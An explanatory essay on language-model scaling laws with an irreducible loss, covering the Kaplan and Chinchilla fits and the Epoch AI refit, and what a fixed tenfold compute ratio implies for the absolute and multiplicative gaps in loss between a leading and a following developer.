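# Scaling laws with an irreducible loss, and what a fixed compute ratio implies for capability

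## What do loss, entropy and a compute ratio mean?

A scaling law is a formula fitted to experiments that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, performance usually means the *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. Using more computing power (*compute*) in training lowers the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found one smooth trend across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The loss can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle, so later formulas include a minimum loss.

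Suppose two developers' compute budgets keep growing, but the leader always trains with ten times the follower's compute. The part of the loss that more compute can still remove stays in a fixed ratio between them, while the difference between their total losses shrinks towards zero because both approach the same floor. Both results follow from the same formula, but it doesn't establish which one describes the leader's advantage at tasks people want a model for, such as writing software.

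People ask what a compute ratio implies for capability because the United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relays a CNBC report that tighter chip restrictions, along with limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. Any such claim assumes some return to compute and some way of measuring the gap.

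### Scoring a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, a sentence begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". In practice, the models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

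From here on, "loss" means *cross-entropy*, the average over a text of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is their average, 1.54 *nats*. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

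The loss on a token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 13.8 nats if the model gave it one chance in a million, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the losses on all the tokens sum to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the entire text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

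Many authors instead report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. In the chocolate example, perplexity is e^1.54, or about 4.6, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to an even choice among 4.6 tokens. Lascarides, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives an example where a cross-entropy of 6 bits corresponds to an even choice among 64 outcomes.

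The test text has to be *held out*, meaning the model did not train on it. Otherwise the model may have memorised it, which makes the loss too low. As Lascarides points out, a loss of 5.2 is neither good nor bad on its own, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Comparing two models therefore requires testing both on the same text.

Comparing two models' losses per token also requires splitting the text into tokens the same way, or correcting for the difference. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 1,000 nats. If one developer's software splits the passage into 400 tokens and the other's into 500, the first model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token and the second 2.0, even though they predict the passage equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obvious problems with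 using the measure across companies.

AI companies have begun to compare their models by loss. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should adopt loss as a common measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with Anthropic's curve. Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line in two segments to the OpenAI losses, which were all measured on one fixed set of held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, so at the earlier rate a difference of only 0.02 nats was about a year's progress.

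Loss is a narrow measure. It describes the model after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. As Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where the model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin would call it an *intrinsic* metric, one that measures a model's quality apart from any application. They write that you have to try a real task to know whether an improvement helps with it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the odd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

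### Why a perfect predictor still has a loss

A biased coin shows where the floor comes from. The coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model of the coin gives heads a probability of 60%. On the 70% of tosses that come up heads, the model pays −ln 0.6, or 0.511 nats. On the other 30% it pays −ln 0.4, or 0.916 nats. Its average loss is therefore

0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.916 = 0.632 nats per toss.

Now replace it with a perfect model, one that gives heads exactly 70%. Nobody can do better than that without seeing the toss in advance. Its loss is

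0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats per toss.

So the perfect model has a loss too, and not a small one. The 0.611 is the coin's *entropy*, the average uncertainty in the coin itself. The remaining 0.022 is the price of believing 60% when the truth is 70%. Its name is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of the model from the truth. In general:

loss = entropy + KL divergence.

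The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A better model can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which depends only on the coin.

Predicting text is like predicting the coin, but with many more possible outcomes at each token. Someone who knew everything about English and Walden Pond still couldn't be sure whether the next word was "blue" or "clear". Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a floor in their data, but wrote that performance must level off before the loss reaches zero. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) then added the floor to the formula as a constant called the *irreducible loss* (often written E in later papers), and called everything above it the *reducible loss*. In the coin example, the irreducible loss is 0.611 and the reducible loss of the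 60% model is 0.022.

Loss splits exactly into entropy and KL divergence for any model, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out. We knew the coin's true probability because we set it at 70%, but nobody knows the true probabilities of English. Researchers can only measure losses and fit a curve to them that includes a constant. To read that constant as the entropy of the text, Henighan and colleagues had to assume that an infinitely large transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), given unlimited data, could match the true distribution exactly. If it couldn't, the constant would also include some error that these models never get rid of, so it would be higher than the real entropy.

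### Counting compute

Developers count training compute in *FLOP*, floating-point operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on.

The 6 comes from a count of operations by Kaplan and colleagues. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The count leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. It also leaves out operations that increase with the length of text the model reads at once, but these were a small fraction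 of the total for the models they mainly studied.

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would require 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 33 hours.

The same compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. *Compute-optimal* training means choosing the split that gives the lowest loss, and the comparison between leader and follower assumes at first that both do this. The *fixed compute ratio*, r, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and it stays the same while both budgets grow. With r = 10, the follower might go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP as the leader goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The rule's factor of 6 cancels in the division, so a small error in the rule hardly affects r as long as it is off by the same factor for both.

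### Power laws

A quantity follows a *power law* when multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, wherever the input starts. Suppose, for illustration, that the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.1. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. If that loss starts at 1 nat, three successive tenfold increases in compute bring it to 0.79, 0.63 and 0.50 nats. Each increase removes 21% of the remaining reducible loss, so the reductions shrink from 0.21 nats to 0.16 and then 0.13. At this rate, halving the reducible loss takes a thousand times the compute, and halving it again takes another thousandfold increase.

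Logarithms make this easy to see on a graph. If R is the reducible loss and R = a × C^−γ, then

log R = log a − γ log C.

That is the equation of a straight line, so a power law is straight when plotted on *log-log* axes, where each equal step is a tenfold increase. The line's downward slope is γ, the *compute exponent*. A bigger γ means a steeper line and more improvement from each tenfold increase in compute.

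Adding a floor of 2 nats to the numbers above gives total losses of 3.00, 2.79, 2.63 and 2.50. The first tenfold increase now cuts the total by 7%, the second by 6% and the third by 5%, so the straight line on log-log axes becomes a curve that gradually flattens. Subtracting the 2 nats makes it straight again. Henighan and colleagues subtracted a fitted floor for each of their models of images, video and mathematics problems, and the reducible losses lay close to straight lines. For language they plotted the total loss, because they could not yet estimate a meaningful floor from their data.

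### Two ways to measure the lead

The *absolute gap* is the follower's loss minus the leader's, in nats per token. The *multiplicative gap* is the follower's reducible loss divided by the leader's, so it has no unit. A multiplicative gap of 2 means the follower has twice as much reducible loss left as the leader.

The coin can show how differently the two behave. Let the follower's model give heads 60% while the leader's gives 65%. Some time later both have improved, and the follower is at 65% while the leader has reached 67.5%. The truth is still 70%. (Compute plays no part in this. The only point is how the two definitions work.)

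| | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Absolute gap | Multiplicative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.0216 | 0.0056 | 0.0160 | 3.8 |
| Later | 0.0056 | 0.0014 | 0.0042 | 3.9 |

The absolute gap (third column) has fallen by about three quarters, while the multiplicative gap (fourth column) has barely changed. Someone who looked only at the absolute gap would conclude that the follower had nearly caught up.

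The ratio of total losses stays close to 1 when the floor makes up most of both, however far apart the models are in what they have left to learn. In the earlier row, the ratio is 0.632 / 0.616, or about 1.03, because both totals consist mostly of the coin's own 0.611 nats. Computing the absolute gap needs only two test scores on the same text, because the floor cancels. The multiplicative gap also needs a value for the floor, which for text is an estimate.

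## What do the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas say about compute?

The floor E and the compute exponent γ come from fitting curves to the losses of real models, and their values are usually taken from two papers. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted power laws with no floor. Two years later a team at DeepMind trained larger models and fitted a formula with a floor.

### Kaplan's laws

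Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had shared in links with a score of at least three. It contained about 23 billion tokens, of which the team kept 660 million for testing. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers.

The depth and width of a model turned out to matter little. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, so a formula could ignore shape and use only the amounts of resources. The team fitted one law for each resource, for cases where that resource was what held the model back:

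L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The first law applies to a model with N parameters, trained on plenty of data until it nearly stops improving. The second applies to a large model trained on only D tokens, where training stops once the test loss no longer falls. The third applies to a compute budget C used as well as possible, with C measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

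Under the third law, a model trained with one petaflop-day of compute reaches a loss of 2.66 nats, and one trained with ten reaches 2.37. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, however low the loss already is. The loss can't keep falling this way to zero, and the paper roughly estimates where the laws must break down. The constant, 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, is the budget at which the predicted loss would be 1 nat. Its value depends on how text is split into tokens, and the paper attaches no fundamental meaning to it.

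The paper also gives a second compute exponent, 0.057, which describes the compute actually used. In most of the runs, the model read about half a million tokens (one *batch*) between parameter updates, which wastes compute early in training. The 0.050 exponent is based on an estimate of the compute the runs would have needed with much smaller batches, and the paper recommends it for predictions.

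Kaplan's team found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," the team wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

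### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and data.

In the first method, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. For each budget, a plot of loss against model size forms a valley, because a small model has too few parameters to fit the data well and a large one uses up the budget before it has trained on enough data. They fitted a parabola to find the model size with the lowest loss. In the third,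 they fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

Chinchilla's three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times larger and trained on roughly three times as much text.

The team checked this directly at 10²¹ FLOP, where the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion under their own first method. They trained a model of about each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every test, including MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored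 60.0%. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, so there was much less evidence at large scale than at small scale.

The formula from the third method is the one that matters for comparing two developers:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from taking a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. The three terms come from an exact decomposition of the loss into the loss of the best possible predictor, the penalty for using only transformers of size N, and the penalty for not finding the best of those transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that each penalty is a power law, the first depending only on N and the second only on D, and checked this only by how well the formula fitted the data.

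### Why there are two sets of constants

Anyone using the formula has to choose between two published fits. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third method. They reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper, where each dot's position gives the model's size and compute and its colour gives the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could recover each loss to within about 0.01 nats. They extracted 245 runs, dropped five outliers that had very little data for their model size and unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

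| Constant | Original fit | Epoch AI refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Rounding was part of the problem with the original formula. The DeepMind paper printed β as 0.28, while the more precise 0.2849 appeared only in comments in the paper's source file. Because D is a huge number, the rounding alone makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

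The larger problem was that the program searching for the best constants averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers much smaller, so the program's stopping rule ended the search too early. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this. The early stop also explains why they had reported that the exponent for model size was between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

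The refit is the better choice. It fits the reconstructed data better even when the original constants are unrounded, and it agrees with the other two methods. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants give an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The refit's constants are still uncertain, especially B, whose standard error is more than half its value. This uncertainty matters less than it appears to, because a slightly different β can make up for a very different B.

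### From the formula to a law for compute

The formula gives the loss for any model size and amount of data. To get the loss for a compute budget, we have to find the best split. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes the data at D = C/(6N), and the formula becomes

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger N makes the second term smaller and the third term larger. At the best N, the derivative of L with respect to N is zero:

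−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the ratio of the model term to the data term is β to α at every budget. In the refit, that ratio is 0.3658 to 0.3478, so the two terms are nearly equal. If the model term were much larger, moving some compute from data to model size would lower the loss.

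Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Now put these back into the two terms. N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the model term, which is proportional to N^(−α), falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). D grows as C^(α/(α+β)), so the data term falls with exactly the same exponent. The two terms therefore combine into one power law:

L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = 6^γ × (A × G^(−α) + B × G^β).

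For the refit, γ = (0.3478 × 0.3658)/0.7136 = 0.178. G is 0.1196, which makes the two terms in the brackets 1,009 and 959. Multiplying their sum by 6^γ = 1.376 gives K of about 2,700 when C is in FLOP. The original constants give γ = 0.155 and K of about 1,075.

The exponent γ also satisfies 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. It is therefore always smaller than both α and β, and about half of either when they are nearly equal, because each increase in compute has to be split between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory suggests α and β of one half in some simplified settings, which would make γ 0.25. They added that future training methods should try to raise α and β above the values they had measured.

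With γ = 0.178, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute. With γ = 0.155, ten times the compute removes 30%, and halving the reducible loss takes 88 times the compute.

We can check the refit against Chinchilla's compute budget, which is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The refit's optimum for that budget is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind used. The predicted loss is 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible.

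The two sets of constants also give different losses:

| Compute (FLOP) | Refit: total loss | Refit: reducible | Original: total loss | Original: reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.306 | 0.488 | 2.295 | 0.602 |
| 10²³ | 2.032 | 0.215 | 1.988 | 0.295 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.912 | 0.095 | 1.838 | 0.145 |

The total losses differ by only 0.01 nats at 10²¹ FLOP, where DeepMind had many runs, and by 0.07 nats at 10²⁵ FLOP. The reducible losses differ widely in every row, because two curves can fit the same data with different values for the irreducible loss.

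### Why 0.05 and 0.18 don't contradict each other

Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 is the rate at which the total loss falls with compute, while the Chinchilla exponent, γ = 0.178, is the rate at which the loss above the floor falls. The larger exponent therefore doesn't mean that the second paper found compute to be more than three times as effective.

One can convert between them at any point on the curve. If the reducible loss follows a power law with exponent γ, the slope of the total loss on log-log axes is γ times the reducible share of the total. Under the refit, one petaflop-day leaves 0.76 nats of reducible loss out of a total of 2.57, or 29%. The slope of the total there is 0.178 × 0.29 = 0.052, almost the same as Kaplan's exponent. But the slope falls as compute grows, from 0.085 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.027 at 10²² FLOP.

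Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the Kaplan data looked like a straight line because the Kaplan team's way of counting compute hides the bend. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes. They left the embedding parameters out of the compute, as the Kaplan team had, and fitted a power law with no floor. It fitted well, with an exponent of 0.069 using the refit's constants and 0.066 using the original ones.

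Pearce and Song compared these with Kaplan's 0.057 and called the results roughly reconciled. That description is fair. The exponent Kaplan recommended for prediction, 0.050, is a little further away, and the two papers used different text and tokens, but most of the apparent threefold difference is gone.

Kaplan's exponent gives the wrong result in the formula with an irreducible loss. It implies that ten times the compute removes only 11% of the reducible loss, while the refit gives 34%.

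### Why the papers disagreed about model size

Kaplan's exponent for the best model size is 0.73 and Chinchilla's is 0.50, so the two really do differ on how to split a compute budget. Kaplan's choice to leave out embedding parameters also explains much of this difference. One of Kaplan's small models had two layers and a width of 128, which is about 393,000 parameters by Kaplan's count, but the embeddings for its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens had another 6.4 million. Embeddings are a small fraction of a model with billions of parameters, so leaving them out distorts the counts for small models far more than for large ones.

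When Pearce and Song reanalyzed the Chinchilla results over Kaplan's range of model sizes, counting parameters as Kaplan did, without the embeddings, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did this with much larger experiments. They analysed over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They began by imitating Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time:

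| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating Kaplan | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The table starts above 0.73 because that was Kaplan's figure after the adjustment for batch size. Before the adjustment it was 0.88.

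The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The *learning rate* is the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters, and *warmup* is an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Many of the small models should have finished training by then, so the long warmup made them need more text, and large models looked better by comparison.

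Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which decayed over 130 billion tokens even in much shorter runs. In the table, correcting this lowers the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last row reaches about 0.50 without any decay. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives a similar explanation, tracing the discrepancy to Kaplan's use of early losses from runs that had not converged. The experiments of Porian and colleagues show that this accounts for at most a small part of the discrepancy.

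### Models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter

The law L(C) assumes compute-optimal training. Many developers depart from it because they also pay to run the model afterwards, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B as trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Epoch AI argues in *Chinchilla Scaling*, its web page about the refit, that the formula in N and D is the most useful of the three Chinchilla methods because it also predicts the loss when N and D are not compute-optimal.

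Putting the LLaMA figures into the refit gives a reducible loss of 0.205 nats. The same compute split optimally would give 0.151, and an optimal split could reach 0.205 with less than a fifth of the compute. (Meta used other text and other tokens, and 1,875 tokens per parameter is far outside the range where DeepMind tested the formula, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

A high ratio of tokens to parameters has little effect on γ if the developer keeps the ratio the same at every scale. N and D then both grow as the square root of compute, so the model term falls with an exponent of α/2 = 0.174 and the data term with an exponent of β/2 = 0.183. Both are close to 0.178, so the developer's loss curve is almost as steep, though higher.

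### How much to trust the exponent

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous. The paper lists the dimensions of 50 models, and a standard formula for calculating parameters from those dimensions gives a different count from the stated one for every model, by up to 15.2%. But the choice of counts hardly changed the fitted constants, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

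They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test how robust the result was. Multiplying every count by the same number changed only A. The exponents were much more sensitive to adding or subtracting a constant from every count, which is roughly the error that leaving out embeddings causes. Under the most extreme distortions, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, while β showed no trend. If β stays at the refit's value, γ would range from 0.13 to 0.21. These distortions were about 40 million parameters either way, and the smallest model had only 42 million, so I would not read that range as a plausible error in the real data.

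Other methods give somewhat lower values of γ. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with more flexible surface-fitting methods on the same 245 reconstructed runs. It finds that the formula fits relatively poorly, and its own method gives γ = 0.16. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to their own best-tuned runs and got an exponent of only about 0.1, at which ten times the compute removes 21% of the reducible loss. Their curve also predicted the loss of a larger run, at 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But all of their budgets were small by Chinchilla's standards, and these runs had no learning-rate decay. In their other experiments, decay seemed to make the loss fall faster as compute grew.

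*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an alternative formula called Farseer, which has nine constants and lets the exponents change with model size. If Farseer is right, γ is only the slope over some range of compute, not a constant. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's exponents but combines model size and data in a way closer to Kaplan's joint formula, where the two don't simply add. On the Farseer data, its formula's error on models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's (0.47 against 1.48). For the most distant predictions, the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

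None of this provides a public fit at the scale of today's largest models to replace the Chinchilla runs. The OpenAI losses are recent enough, but Cotra and Denain plot them against release date, so the slope combines the effects of more compute and better training methods. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports using better methods to match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. If a new method makes each FLOP as effective as ten were before and leaves γ at 0.178, K falls by a third.

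With any of these constants, the reducible loss becomes small relative to the irreducible loss E as compute grows. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), a study of errors in the parabola method, notes that at large enough budgets E dominates and every way of splitting compute between parameters and data gives about the same loss. Under the refit, the reducible loss at 10²⁷ FLOP is 0.04 nats, about 2% of the total.

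## What does a fixed compute ratio do to the gap in loss?

Suppose the leader and the follower are on the same curve, L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ). They train on the same kind of text with the same algorithms, and both split their compute optimally between model size and data. The leader trains with compute C and the follower with C/r. The leader's reducible loss is K × C^(−γ), and the follower's is

K × (C/r)^(−γ) = r^γ × K × C^(−γ).

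Dividing the follower's reducible loss by the leader's cancels both K and C:

multiplicative gap = r^γ.

Subtracting instead of dividing gives

absolute gap = K × C^(−γ) × (r^γ − 1).

The multiplicative gap doesn't depend on C, so it stays the same however large the two budgets become. The absolute gap is a constant times the leader's reducible loss, so it shrinks at the same rate as that loss and tends to zero.

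With r = 10 and the refit's γ of 0.178, r^γ is 1.51, so the follower always has 51% more reducible loss than the leader. The absolute gap is therefore always 51% of the leader's reducible loss. It shrinks because both developers are running out of loss to remove, even though the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's compute.

The 51% applies equally to the model-size and data terms of the loss. Under the refit, the best use of ten times the compute is a model 3.26 times as large, trained on 3.07 times as much text. The follower's model term is therefore 3.26^0.3478 = 1.51 times the leader's, and its data term is 3.07^0.3658 = 1.51 times the leader's. The leader's best choice at 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1.0 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, and the follower's at 10²⁵ FLOP is about 310 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens.

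### A tenfold lead in numbers

A ratio of ten is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. That spending covers all compute, including experiments and serving users, so the ratio between two particular training runs could be quite different. For single models, Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and, in what it calls a speculative guess, 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, ten times as much.

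With the refit's constants, a tenfold lead works out as follows:

| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Absolute gap | Multiplicative gap | Follower's total loss is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 0.143 | 0.048 | 1.51 | 2.5% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0.032 | 1.51 | 1.7% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 1.51 | 1.1% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 1.51 | 0.8% |

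Each row has ten times the compute of the row above, so the follower's reducible loss in any row equals the leader's in the row above. The absolute gap is therefore the amount the leader's loss fell from the previous row, which gets smaller further down the table.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. At that compute, the refit gives a gap of 0.024 nats. But training Chinchilla took only 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and nearly all the runs behind the refit used far less, so every row is an extrapolation and the gaps aren't known to the three decimal places shown.

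The absolute gap tends to zero as both budgets grow, but each halving takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, or about 49 times. The gap is a fixed share of the leader's reducible loss, so that loss has to halve too. The follower's budget also has to grow 49-fold to keep the ratio at ten. Going from the second row to a gap of 0.016 nats would take the leader from 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Reducing the gap to a quarter of its original size would take about 2,400 times the original compute.

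Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, interpret a difference in loss as the extra nats per token that the worse model needs to encode a text. In the first row of the table, the follower needs 48,000 more nats than the leader to encode a million tokens, or about 8.7 kilobytes on top of the leader's 345. In the last row, it needs 2.5 kilobytes on top of 333. Someone who used language models only to compress files would soon have no reason to pay for the leader's model.

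The total losses converge in the last column because both consist mostly of E. Perplexity converges too. The follower's perplexity is 4.9% higher than the leader's in the first row (a factor of e^0.048) and 1.4% higher in the last row.

### Other ratios and other exponents

Changing r changes the size of both gaps but not how they behave as compute grows. With the leader at 10²⁶ FLOP, the refit gives:

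| Compute ratio, r | Follower's compute (FLOP) | Follower's reducible loss | Absolute gap | Multiplicative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.076 | 0.014 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 0.032 | 1.51 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.115 | 0.052 | 1.83 |

Tripling the compute ratio from 10 to 30 raises the multiplicative gap only from 1.51 to 1.83. For the follower to have twice the leader's reducible loss, the leader would need 49 times its compute, the same factor as before for halving the reducible loss.

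The gap in loss depends as much on the exponent as on the compute ratio. Gundlach and colleagues use the original Chinchilla constants, with γ = 0.155, so a tenfold lead leaves the follower with 43% more reducible loss instead of 51%. With the exponent of about 0.1 that Porian and colleagues found in their own runs, the follower would have only 26% more.

A smaller exponent also makes the absolute gap last longer. Halving it takes 88 times the compute at γ = 0.155 and about 1,000 times at γ = 0.1. When compute has a weak effect on loss, a tenfold lead buys a smaller proportional advantage, but that advantage in nats also wears away more slowly. Someone who thinks the returns to compute are poor therefore can't conclude from this alone that the absolute gap will soon vanish. (Any fitted value of γ also depends on the value of E that goes with it.)

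### The same lead under Kaplan's formula

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the whole loss is a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.050. At every scale, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a total loss 10^0.050 times the leader's, or 12% higher. Under the refit, the follower's total loss is only 1.1% higher when the leader is at 10²⁷ FLOP.

For small budgets the two formulas nearly agree:

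| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Absolute gap, Kaplan | Absolute gap, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.18 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.14 | 0.021 |

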